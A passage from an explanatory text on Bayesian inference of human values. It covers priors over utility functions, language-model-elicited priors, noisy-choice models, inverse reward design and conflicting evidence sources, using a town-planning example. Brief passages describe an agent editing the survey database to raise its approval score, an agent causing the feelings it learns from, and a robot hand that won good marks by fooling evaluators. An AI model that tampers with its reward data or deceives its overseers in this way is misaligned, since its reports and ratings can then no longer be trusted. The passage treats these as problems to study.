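A candidate utility function with an n-bit description gets a starting probability of 2^-n, the chance of producing that description by tossing a coin for each bit. These probabilities add up to at most 1 if no description is the beginning of a longer one. Each extra bit halves a candidate's probability, so 3 extra bits divide it by 8.

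A prior that gives higher probability to shorter descriptions keeps the agent from favoring utility functions that fit the evidence only because they list it. For example, the description of a function that values only one exact sequence of purchases grows with every purchase, while the description of "prefers apples to oranges" stays the same length.

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Suppose candidate A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 13. A then has a probability of 8/9, and the agent builds the park. But a housing department might design a language with a short word for a home and none for a meadow. In that language the lengths could be reversed, and the agent would build housing.

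The usual defence is that any general programming language can imitate any other using a translation program. A candidate's lengths in two languages therefore differ by at most the length of a translator, however complicated the candidate is. With enough evidence, this difference stops mattering. Two surveys in favour of homes multiply B's odds by nine, which more than offsets 3 bits. But a translator can easily take hundreds of bits, and each survey offsets only about 1.6. The defence doesn't help if two candidates predict the same evidence, since their relative odds then always stay where the prior set them.

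### Whether complex values can have a simple description

Many AI alignment researchers, including Yudkowsky, hold that human values are complex, meaning that no short description captures everything people care about. If so, a simplicity prior seems to favour the wrong candidates. Suppose the right utility function has fifty features, each with a weight that takes 4 bits to write down. With a 10-bit heading to introduce the weights, its description takes 210 bits. Candidate A's description takes 10, so A starts out 2²⁰⁰ times as probable.

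The prior penalizes complex values less than this suggests. There are 2²⁰⁰ ways to fill in the fifty weights, and their probabilities add up to 2⁻¹⁰, the same as A's. The agent therefore starts out giving as much probability to "some mixture of fifty things matters" as to "only nature matters", though it has no idea which mixture it would be.

Another reply is that a short rule can point to complex values. "Whatever the residents would want if they knew the facts" fits on one line, but the function it picks out may be as complex as the residents themselves. This only works if the agent already has a good model of the residents. The description must also define "want" and "knew the facts", and those definitions may not be short.

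Short rules can also describe the wrong goal. "Whatever raises the approval score in the survey database" is probably easier to define than what residents want. If its definition is 20 bits shorter, it starts out about a million times as probable. As long as the database is accurate, survey results fit both goals equally well. The agent then has a reason to edit the database, since that could raise the score. A theorem covered in the section on behaviour as evidence shows that simplicity doesn't separate a person's values from her errors either.

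### Simplicity and moral realism

It is also unclear why the right moral theory should be simple. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that only moral realists can appeal to the most natural reason for expecting simplicity. Zhao counts as a realist anyone who believes in moral truths in a demanding sense, even if they think those truths depend on people's minds.

If two students hand in identical essays, we conclude that they worked together, because identical essays are far more probable if they did. The argument applies the same reasoning to moral theories, which can explain why injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness all seem wrong. If *n* possible duties are unrelated, there are 2ⁿ combinations of duties that might hold, and only one matches what we observe. If a single feature, such as causing suffering, makes acts wrong, there are only as many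 combinations as there are possible features. With ten duties and five features, the observed pattern has a probability of 1/1,024 if the duties are unrelated and 1/5 if one feature explains them all, which favours the single-feature theory by a factor of about 205.

That number overstates the advantage of simplicity because it treats the unrelated duties as coin tosses, when someone who believes in many duties can reasonably expect injury and betrayal both to be wrong. The argument also puts this advantage in the likelihood rather than the prior. A length penalty of one bit for each of ten yes-or-no answers gives the same factor of 1/1,024, so a designer who applied both the argument and the penalty would count the same thing twice.

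Even among realists, the conclusion depends on how much they trust their moral judgements. W. D. Ross thought our basic duties were self-evident, so he accepted a theory with several of them. Michael Huemer thinks intuitions are often mistaken, so he is more willing to overrule them for a simpler theory. The section on moral intuitions covers when the prior should outweigh them.

Anti-realists can't say that simple theories are more likely to be true, so Zhao looks for other reasons they might give:

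- **Convenience.** A simple theory might be easier to use. But people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, whereas applying utilitarianism can require forbidding calculations. Convenience also gives no way to decide how many firm judgements a simpler theory is worth.
- **Fairness.** Shelly Kagan objects to distinctions that no deeper principle explains, such as a slaveholder's distinction by skin colour. But most people think drowning someone is worse than letting him drown, and would keep that view even if nothing deeper explained it. Every theory also has to stop explaining somewhere.
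- **Taste.** Jonathan Bennett wants general principles because he wants his attitudes to hang together. Zhao replies that morality makes demands on everyone, so it would be self-assertive to condemn other people on the basis of a preference they don't share.

Zhao doesn't claim to have covered every possible defence, but the result matters for the choice of target. If the target is what Ruth wants, there is a fact about her psychology, and the designer can use simplicity to guess it. The guess may be poor, since psychological research cited by Zhao traces everyday moral judgement to a fast, complex system that is hard to put into rules. Where Ruth's values are undefined, there is no such fact to guess, and a preference for simplicity only expresses the designer's taste.

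### Learning the prior from other people

If the target is what a person wants, the designer can find out what similar people want and start from there. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, developed this approach for women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. Each outcome combined five things: the test, whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the woman knew, and whether she could have a later pregnancy. Dropping the unlikely combinations still left 66 outcomes. Interviewers could cover about ten outcomes an hour, and people's answers became less consistent as they tired.

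Chajewska and Koller therefore treated a woman's utilities as unknown quantities with a probability distribution, which they learned from earlier interviews. Their model has three parts:

- Each person belongs to one of several types, and type *t* has probability *P(t)*.
- Within a type, people's weights on the parts of the utility function follow a normal distribution with its own average and spread.
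- The utilities a person states are the ones her weights imply, plus random error.

The prior for a new person's weights *w* is then a mixture of normal distributions, or Gaussians:

$$P(w) = \sum_t P(t)\, N(w;\, \mu_t, \Sigma_t)$$

Here μₜ is the average for type *t*, and Σₜ describes how the weights vary together. Nobody knows in advance who belongs to which type, so the algorithm starts with guesses, estimates each type's average and spread from them, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until they settle. It also works when some answers are missing.

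With a mixture prior, a person's answer to one question can change the agent's estimates of many of her other preferences. Suppose data from nearby towns show that 60 percent of people are of a type that puts a weight of 0.8 on nature, and the rest put 0.3 on it. The average weight is 0.6, so the agent would build the mixed site for a new resident. She then says she would pay a levy to plant street trees. In the data, 90 percent of the first type and 30 percent of the second would pay it. The probability that she is of the first type rises to 0.82 and her expected weight on nature to 0.71, so the agent would build her the park, although she has said nothing about the plot.

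The real data came from the 51 of 70 women who completed an interview about 22 outcomes. They answered in two ways, by choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble and by marking a point on a scale. These methods are known to give very different numbers, so the researchers analysed them separately. They compared models with one, two or three types. Models with three types fitted best for both methods, and models with more than one type scored substantially higher than models with one.

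The details of those types deserve less trust. When Chajewska and Koller tested the algorithm on artificial data from two types, it always chose the same pair of structures from samples of 10 to 100 people, whatever the true structures were. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right. They acknowledge that 51 women are too few to reveal the true structure. But a prior can be useful even if its structure is wrong. In the artificial tests, estimates of people's weights had smaller errors when they used a prior than when they used only people's answers.

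Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, add another level, to explain how children learn morality from a few examples. In their model, a moral theory is a set of weights on six principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's group and for everyone, and two kinds of reciprocity. The weights of person *i* in group *g* vary around the norm of the group:

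$$W_i \sim N(W^{g}_{\text{norm}}, \Sigma^{g})$$

The learner infers the norm together with each person's weights, so observing one member of a group also informs its estimates for the others, including people it has never observed.

Suppose Ruth's neighbours put an average weight of 0.6 on nature, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her own answers give an estimate of 0.9, with a standard error of 0.2. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty, here 100 and 25, which gives a combined estimate of 0.66. The neighbours' average has less influence as the agent collects more of Ruth's answers. With four times as many, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the combined estimate moves to 0.75.

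Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model in a simulated society of twenty agents in two groups. The learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own kin and group. It soon inferred their weights but remained quite uncertain about the other group, as it should. However, the simulation drew its agents from the kind of distribution the learner assumed, and real societies may not fit that assumption. The researchers call their specific choice of priors provisional.

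Population data can mislead when new people differ from the old ones. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) tested a recommendation system that starts from a mixture of types learned from earlier users. The early benefit was larger when new users were more like the earlier ones. When the two groups differed severely, the worst-served users no longer benefited. Simpler systems that relied on recorded attributes stopped improving when people with the same attributes had opposite tastes. The town would face both problems if it used data on current residents to plan for newcomers.

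A more basic limit is that the share of people who hold a view gives a probability only for some questions. If 60 percent of residents put nature first, the probability that a randomly chosen resident does so is 0.6, but it doesn't follow that the probability that nature actually matters most is also 0.6.

### Expert opinion

If the target is moral truth, one possible source of starting probabilities is what philosophers believe. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 philosophers in 2020. About 37 percent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32 percent towards deontology (which starts from duties), and 31 percent towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Respondents could choose more than one.

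A vote share doesn't measure how confident the voters are. If a hundred philosophers each gave consequentialism a credence of 0.51 and deontology 0.49, consequentialism would get every vote, but their average credence in it would be only 0.51. Collecting credences instead of votes would avoid this problem.

The designer also has to judge how reliable and how independent the experts are. Suppose 60 of a hundred philosophers favour A and 40 favour B, and the designer started at even odds:

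| Assumption about the philosophers | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Each is right with probability 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each is right with probability 0.55, but they amount to only ten independent opinions | 0.60 |
| Each is right with probability 0.55, independently | 0.98 |

In the last row, the 20 extra votes for A multiply its odds by (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55. In the middle row, the two extra votes multiply its odds by only about 1.5. The last row is unrealistic because philosophers read the same books and learn from one another. But nobody can measure how often philosophers are right about fundamental moral questions, so the designer has little evidence for choosing between the other rows. People with certain moral views may also be more likely to become philosophers.

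"Consequentialism" covers countless theories that disagree about what has value, so it isn't a single utility function. The designer has to divide its share of the probability among those theories, which brings back the problem of counting. Surveys of experts are more useful for spotting omissions. If a third of specialists accept a kind of theory that has almost no probability in the pool, the designer should have a good reason for disagreeing.

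### Language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so a designer without a survey could ask a model for a prior. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested this on seven datasets of choices people made in surveys or on real journeys, mainly using Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights.

For a Swiss survey about trains, cars and a proposed magnetic railway called Swissmetro, the researchers described a traveller to the model, such as a woman of 39 to 54 on her way to work. They asked it for quantities with natural units, such as how many francs she would pay to save an hour, because utilities have no natural unit and a model therefore has no way to judge their size. They converted the answers into weights in a utility function, centred a normal distribution on them, and updated it with Bayes' rule as the traveller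 made choices. In AutoElicit, an earlier method, the model gives the weights directly. Before seeing any of a person's choices, AutoElicit was more accurate than the newer method on the Swiss survey but less accurate on three of the other datasets.

The paper compared the result with an "uninformed" prior centred on zero and a prior fitted to other people's choices in the same survey. The table gives the percentage of a person's choices that each prior predicted correctly before it was updated on any of them, for 100 people per dataset. The predictions in the last column also use the personal details.

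| | Uninformed | Model, task only | Model, with personal details | Other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London journeys | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
| Electric cars | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

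With personal details, the model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The largest gains are partly due to the uninformed prior's poor performance. On Swissmetro and the London journeys, it did worse than random guessing, because averaging over weights centred on zero biases it toward options with extreme features.

Personal details lowered accuracy on four of the seven datasets, so much of the model's useful knowledge was about the task rather than the individual. A small amount of real data was also enough to match the model's prior. By a measure that penalises confident mistakes, the prior was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it was about as useful as a survey of at most six people, except for beer, where the figure was about 65. On three datasets, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap between the model's prior and the uninformed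 one. All seven datasets are public, so the model's training text may have included analyses of some of them, an advantage it wouldn't have on a new question.

The model's ranges were also far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each quantity in the Swiss survey, and had to widen those ranges about 16-fold before learning was as fast as with a prior that had a fixed, broad spread. Suppose a model estimates Ruth's weight on nature at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but her answers average 0.4, each with an error of 0.2. After sixteen answers, the estimate has moved only halfway, to 0.55. If the designer makes the prior 16 times as wide, a single answer accounts for 94 percent of the estimate.

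Larger models have shown the same fault. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six frontier models of the time for priors over real-world quantities in areas such as health and finance. The priors were about as useful as five data points, and a model's confidence had little to do with its accuracy. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that *OpenEstimate* also found that more reasoning effort made little difference. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a designer should set the spread herself until she has checked their calibration.

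Whoever sets the prior can also let users correct it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that shows a user in plain language, after each choice, what it has inferred about her preferences. The user confirms or edits these statements, and the system centres a prior on the result. A user could then say that she picked a plan for its view and not for its wildlife, which her choice alone wouldn't have revealed.

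In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) elicited moral judgements without using human labels. They used an algorithm that searches for labels that are coherent with one another according to the model, and tested it with four models on three benchmarks. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on human labels, or better. This is good evidence that language models contain a lot of information about human moral opinion, but much weaker evidence about moral truth, because people wrote the answers that the benchmarks count as correct.

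A model's own moral judgements can still differ from people's. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave many models a questionnaire about the moral concerns behind their judgements. Their answers differed from one another and from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. A designer who wants a prior over human values should therefore ask a model to predict people's answers rather than give its own. If the town's earlier surveys were in the model's training text, they have already shaped the prior, so she should not count them again as new evidence.

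### Recovering from a bad start

*The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment on how much the starting probabilities matter. The researchers filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. A neural network learned to infer from their faces which event had just occurred, and the researchers used its output to work out how the viewers ranked the three events.

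Three events have six possible rankings. Cui and colleagues started the inference from six different priors, ran it 100 times, and recovered the true ranking from four of the priors. The hardest prior to overcome gave a probability of 0.9 to a ranking that correctly put the passenger first but swapped the two collisions. Viewers reacted in much the same way to both kinds of collision, which probably explains the difficulty. A nearly correct prior can therefore be harder to overcome than a plainly wrong one. The other five rankings shared the remaining 0.1, so the odds against the true ranking were 45 to one. The agent would need 40 reactions to overcome those odds if each reaction were 10 percent more probable under the true ranking, or six if each were twice as probable.

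Cui and colleagues recommend a uniform prior when nothing justifies a biased one. That is sensible for three events, because everyone agrees that there are six possible rankings, but the town's designer has no agreed list of possibilities to assign equal probabilities to.

The algorithm can also keep the result close to the starting point. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) re-examined an earlier Bayesian method for inferring rewards from behaviour. It found that the method's initial reward function mattered most, and that running the method improved on that function consistently but only slightly.

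Later work has examined how strong an agent's prior should be. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes software that routes each query to one of several language models. Its designers gave the prior as much weight as about 1,164 observations. A prior that strong helps when it is right, but can mislead the system for hundreds of queries when it is wrong. Data override a weak prior within tens of queries, but a weak prior helps less at the start. Although the paper isn't about values, the same trade-off applies to a prior over utility functions.

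The designer can limit the damage from a bad prior by averaging several priors. If she averages five, each candidate keeps at least a fifth of the probability that any one of the five priors gave it. In the taxi experiment, averaging the worst prior with a uniform one would reduce the odds against the truth from 45 to one to 5.7 to one, and the agent would need 19 weak reactions instead of 40 to overcome them. The designer still has to choose which priors to average, and near-copies count twice here too. If she included the worst prior twice and the uniform one once, the odds would be 9.5 to one and the agent would need 24 reactions.

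## Using what people do, say and feel as evidence

Ruth votes for housing over a park. To use her vote as evidence, the agent needs to know how probable that vote would be if candidate B (homes) were right and how probable it would be if candidate A (nature) were. Both probabilities come from a likelihood, which here is an assumption about how people's values lead to their behaviour. In the examples below, the target is what Ruth wants. If the target were a moral truth, the designer would also need a view about how Ruth's wants relate to that truth.

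### The noisy-choice formula

People mostly choose what they prefer, and they slip more often when the options are close in value. The usual model gives each option a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility:

$$P(a \mid U) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

The sum runs over every option *b* the person had, and β is called the rationality parameter. If B is right, housing is worth 1 to Ruth and the park is worth 0. With β at 2, she votes for housing with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If A is right, the values are reversed and she votes for housing with probability 0.12. One vote for housing therefore raises B from 0.5 to 0.88. Other values of β lead to very different conclusions from the same vote:

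| Rationality parameter | B after one vote for housing | B after three votes for housing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.002 |

If the parameter is 0, Ruth votes at random, so the agent learns nothing from her vote. If it is negative, she tends to choose what she values least, so her vote for housing is evidence that she prefers nature. The residents' survey in the earlier examples, which favoured the right candidate three times in four, corresponds to a parameter of about 1.1.

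The agent also has to know what the alternatives were. If the ballot includes the mixed site and Ruth votes for it, the probability of B rises only to 0.53, because the mixed site is a decent second choice under both candidates. If the only choice is between housing and the toxic waste dump, which is worth −4 under A and 0 under B, a vote for housing lowers the probability of B slightly, to 0.47, because someone who loves nature would want even more to avoid the dump.

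A parameter that is too high makes the agent overconfident. Suppose Ruth prefers nature but pays so little attention that her true parameter is 0.5. She then votes for housing 38 percent of the time, and about a third of the time she votes for it at least twice in three ballots. An agent that assumes a parameter of 2 would then give B a probability of at least 0.88. Errors that always go the same way do more damage. If Ruth ticks the first box on every ballot and the town always lists housing first, after ten ballots the same agent would give B odds of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one.

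### Where the noise comes from

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. They survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour. In the economists' version, Ruth always picks the option that is best for her, but its value includes a part that the observer can't see. Perhaps a friend has asked her for help with a petition. If these hidden parts follow a certain bell-like distribution, her choice probabilities, as the observer sees them, exactly match the noisy-choice formula, and β is one divided by the scale of the hidden parts.

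The probabilities are the same whether Ruth slips or has hidden reasons, but an agent acting for her should respond differently in each case. Suppose she usually votes for housing but once votes for the park. The agent should still build housing if that vote was a slip, but if she had a reason, it should find out what the reason was.

For choices with long-term consequences, the formula uses the total reward a person can expect after each option, so it requires a model of what she expects to happen. Rawat and Rust describe an application in which researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. There is less reason to trust the formula when residents vote on what to do with a flood plain, because they rarely make that choice, whereas drivers choose routes often and mostly know the roads.

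### Strength of preference

In the formula, β and the utilities appear only multiplied together. Suppose Ruth chooses housing over the park 88 percent of the time, and her neighbour Sam chooses the park 73 percent of the time. If both have a β of 2, the difference between the two plans is worth 1 to Ruth and 0.5 to Sam, so adding up their utilities favours housing. If Sam is less careful and has a β of 1, the difference is worth 1 to him too, and the two plans tie. Their choices are the same in both cases. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like a much less rational player with a lot at stake.

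This does little harm when the agent considers only one person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that using the wrong rationality parameter amounts to rescaling the person's reward function, which leaves her preferences unchanged. The person's shortfall from the model's best behaviour grows with the square of the mismatch, so a slightly wrong parameter matters little. But the scale of each reward function matters when the agent averages over several people or candidates, and watching more choices of this kind won't reveal it.

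People's occasional mistakes help us measure how strongly they prefer one thing to another. If someone always chooses housing, we learn only that she ranks it first, not how strongly she prefers it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves a related result about people who are still learning what they like. If we assume only that a learner's average results approach the best possible, we can infer which action she prefers in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If we instead assume that she chooses noisily, we can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she has been in each situation.

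### Comparisons and corrections

Developers of language models often collect comparisons, in which paid workers say which of two answers is better. Some workers are careless, and a few click at random to earn money faster. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker *s* a separate parameter and estimate it together with the items' rewards *r*:

$$P(\text{worker } s \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta_s (r_i - r_j)}}$$

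Here β, a worker's reliability, runs from 1 for an ideal worker through 0 for a random one to −1 for one who deliberately gives the wrong answer. Shejole and colleagues tested the method on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers said which of two people looked older in photographs, and checked the results against the people's real ages. Estimating reliability raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only from 79.01 to 79.21 percent, but the dataset's compilers had already removed workers who failed easy questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated bad workers until they made up 44 percent of all workers, methods that treated everyone as equally reliable became much less accurate, while theirs remained among the best.

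They had to fix the scale of the rewards by convention, for the same reason as with Ruth and Sam. The comparisons don't determine the sign either, because reversing every reward and every worker's reliability leaves all the probabilities the same. We therefore can't distinguish honest workers who find one face older from saboteurs who find it younger. The comparisons show which workers agree, but we need an outside assumption, such as that most of them are trying to answer correctly, to tell which group is right.

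We can treat a correction as a choice between intervening and letting the agent continue. Suppose the agent announces that it will build a park, and a resident can get it to build housing instead by attending a long meeting. If attending lowers her utility by 0.3, she has a net gain of 0.7 from going if B is right and a net loss of 1.3 if A is right. With β at 2, she goes with probability 0.80 under B and 0.07 under A, so seeing her at the meeting raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.92.

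Her absence is evidence too, and lowers B to 0.18. But if she works nights and attending would reduce her utility by 1.5, her absence lowers B only to 0.42. An agent that ignored this reduction would interpret busy people's absence as approval.

The parameter also needn't be the same for every kind of evidence. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites research on how rationality varies between comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. It proposes also varying the parameter with how likely a particular response is to reflect a known bias. Discarding every answer to a question that tends to mislead people would also lose the answers of those who weren't misled.

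### Traces of past choices

An agent can learn from choices it never saw, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a method that treats the present state of an environment as the last step of a history. The method calculates the probability of that state under each reward function by summing the probabilities of the histories that could have led to it.

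For example, someone has kept the old drainage ditch on the town's plot clear for decades. Suppose that would happen with probability 0.8 if residents cared most about flood safety (candidate C) and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of C then rises from 0.01 to 0.07, which isn't enough to change the plan. But the value of calling the river authority rises from 0.009 to 0.067, so the agent has more reason to call before filling in the ditch.

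### Scores that a designer wrote

Sometimes people write down a reward function directly. Inverse reward design, proposed by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017, treats that function as evidence of what they want instead of taking it literally. Designers usually adjust a reward function until it works well in the places where they test it, so it shows what they want there but may show little about what they want elsewhere.

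In the version that Krasheninnikov and colleagues give, the probability that a designer writes a score *s* depends on how good the resulting behaviour is by her true utility function *U*:

$$P(s \mid U) \propto e^{U(\text{what an agent maximising } s \text{ does in the tests})}$$

Suppose the town once bought a planning program whose designer considered two scores, "number of homes" and "number of homes, minus flood damage". She tested the program only on hills, where both scores led to the same buildings. Under the formula, she is then equally likely to write either score, whatever she thinks about floods. Her choice of the simpler score is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to floods, so the agent should keep C at its previous probability and check before it builds on the flood plain.

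The result changes if she also tested the program beside the river. Suppose the program builds houses there under the simpler score and a park under the longer one. If she cares about flood safety, the houses are worth 0 and the park 1, so she keeps the simpler score with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. If she cares only about homes, she keeps it with probability 0.73, so the omission is now evidence against C.

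This makes a list of test conditions almost as useful as the score itself. The likelihood also assumes that the designer looked at the results. If her notes list a test by the river that she never ran, the agent would still draw a conclusion from it.

### Feelings

People also learn about their own values. Someone may think she wants to live by a river, try it for a year, and conclude that she was mistaken. She seems to have gained evidence about her values, although facts about the world don't by themselves imply what anyone should want.

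In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people treat felt reward, the brain's signals of pleasure, disgust and so on, as evidence about their values. On this account, pleasure isn't the thing people value, any more than a thermometer reading is the temperature.

If feelings are evidence of what someone values, other causes can explain them away. Suppose Ruth walks across the plot and feels disgusted. She would feel this with probability 0.2 if she valued nature most (A) and 0.6 if she valued homes most (B), so her disgust raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.75. Then she notices a cloud of midges, which on their own would have disgusted her with probability 0.9 whatever she valued. Her disgust now has a probability of 0.92 under A and 0.96 under B, so the probability of B falls back to 0.51. A simple reinforcement learner would have learned to avoid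 the plot whether or not the midges caused the disgust.

The post describes values as "fictional" in the way Harry Potter is. We can have true and false beliefs about him even though we see him only through books and films, and we see our values only through reward signals. This is a reply to a sceptic who might doubt that Ruth has anything to learn about, since her feelings could keep changing without ever approaching a fixed set of values. The comparison also suggests that some questions about her values have no answer, as is often the case for details the books don't mention. That is close to Armstrong's view that values are partly undefined. An agent could therefore learn a good deal about what Ruth wants from the reward she feels, but it shouldn't assume that enough feelings would settle every question. The agent could also cause those feelings itself, which is part of the problem of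 keeping it from steering its own evidence.

### What the evaluator thinks happened

In an early experiment on learning from human feedback, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave the hand good marks because they thought it was holding the ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, argue that such marks are still good evidence if the agent treats them as ratings of what the evaluator believed was happening. These evaluators showed that they liked grasping, not the hand's position in front of the ball.

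In their model, an evaluator thinks in terms of features. Her feedback on an observation *o* is

$$\text{feedback}(o) = \sum_i \text{believed}_i(o)\; r_i$$

where believed*ᵢ*(*o*) is how much of feature *i* she thinks is present and *rᵢ* is how much she likes it. The real value of an outcome uses the same weights but the true amounts. If the agent knows what she believes, it can often solve for the weights.

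Suppose Ruth scores three building projects, each with ten homes:

| Project | True flood risk | Flood risk Ruth believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside | None | None | 10 |
| Blocked drain underground | High | None | 10 |
| Standing water in the street | High | High | 4 |

An agent that saw only the hillside and the blocked drain, and assumed that Ruth noticed everything, would conclude that she doesn't mind floods, while an agent that knew she had missed the drain would not yet know her view of floods. The third project shows that a high flood risk lowers her rating by 6 points, so the agent can work out that she would have given the second project a 4 if she had known about the drain. Lang and Forré have a similar example with computer code. When an evaluator overlooks a security flaw, the value she places on such flaws remains unknown. One case in which she notices the flaw is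 enough to determine it, even though her earlier mistake remains in the data.

Their general result is that feedback determines the value of every outcome if each outcome's feature amounts can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the amounts the evaluator believes she has seen. This requires the agent to know her beliefs and the features she uses, which is a lot to ask. Lang and Forré show that a different model of the evaluator can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can and leaves no ambiguity about the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is purely theoretical.

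A person's behaviour doesn't always reveal her beliefs either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour leaves unknown about an agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about cause and effect. If Ruth votes against the park, she may dislike parks or may believe that this one would attract rats. To predict how she would vote if the town promised to keep rats out, we need to know what she believes about them.

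### When two sources conflict

Alice says she wants the healthy avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this example to show what can go wrong when an agent combines two kinds of evidence. A method that learns from her words assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her choices assigns a high probability to cake. At least one of these methods rests on a bad assumption. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may choose cake in moments of weakness.

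Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods, which works well if both are right. Suppose the town's utility function is *w*A + (1 − *w*)B. Residents' statements suggest that *w*, the weight on nature, is 0.9, and their purchases suggest that it is 0.1, each with a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the combined estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.035. The agent is now more confident than it would be with either source alone, even though 0.5 is eight standard errors away from each source's estimate.

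The agent would do better to allow that a source may be broken. If each source has a 10 percent chance of being uninformative, and *w* could be anything from 0 to 1 beforehand, about 47 percent of the probability ends up near 0.9 and another 47 percent near 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so an agent that had to act immediately would still build the mixed site. But finding out which source was right is now worth about 0.24 to the agent, while the overconfident agent sees almost no reason to ask.

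Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four requirements for a combined distribution over reward functions:

- **Separate errors.** If each source may be wrong about some features, the distribution should include every mixture that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other.
- **Intermediate trade-offs.** Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books the cheapest. An assistant choosing among flights from one dollar and nine hours to nine dollars and one hour should consider the options in between too.
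- **Agreement.** If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it as well.
- **Balance.** If the sources recommend different behaviours, each should get about the same probability.

No method they examined fully met all four requirements. Their main proposal, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates a set of behaviours, with a random share following one source and the rest following the other. It then finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set, and repeats the process many times to obtain a distribution over reward functions. A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates agents that follow the mixtures described in the first requirement.

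| Method | Separate errors | Intermediate trade-offs | Agreement | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the two reward functions | No | No | Partly | No |
| Assume normally distributed errors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |

An agent that follows any reward function in MIRD's distribution provably does at least as well, measured by the true reward function, as it would by following the worse of the two sources. This guarantee is modest because both sources may be bad.

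One test of the methods used a small simulated kitchen and an agent that tries to keep its options open. The agent can turn flour into dough and then into cake or toast, or use the flour directly for pasta. One source values cake at 3 and toast at 0, the other values toast at 3 and cake at 0, and both value pasta at 1. If one of the sources is entirely right, pasta is never best, so the agent should make dough while it finds out which source that is. But if each source's 3 is a separate mistake, pasta may be best, so the agent should keep the flour. As expected, the agent kept the flour when using methods that allow for separate errors, and made dough when using methods that rely on what the sources agree on.

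The same evidence therefore supports opposite actions, depending on how the designer thinks her sources mislead her. In the town's case, she needs to ask why residents' words and purchases differ. If many of them can't afford a house near a park, their purchases are misleading about how much they value nature, but may still be a good guide to what they want in a home.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't determine values

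Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an agent could learn if it knew exactly how a person would behave in every situation. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives her values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both from it.

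Suppose Ruth votes for housing whenever she can. Each of these accounts predicts her votes perfectly:

| What Ruth values | How she chooses | Her vote |
|---|---|---|
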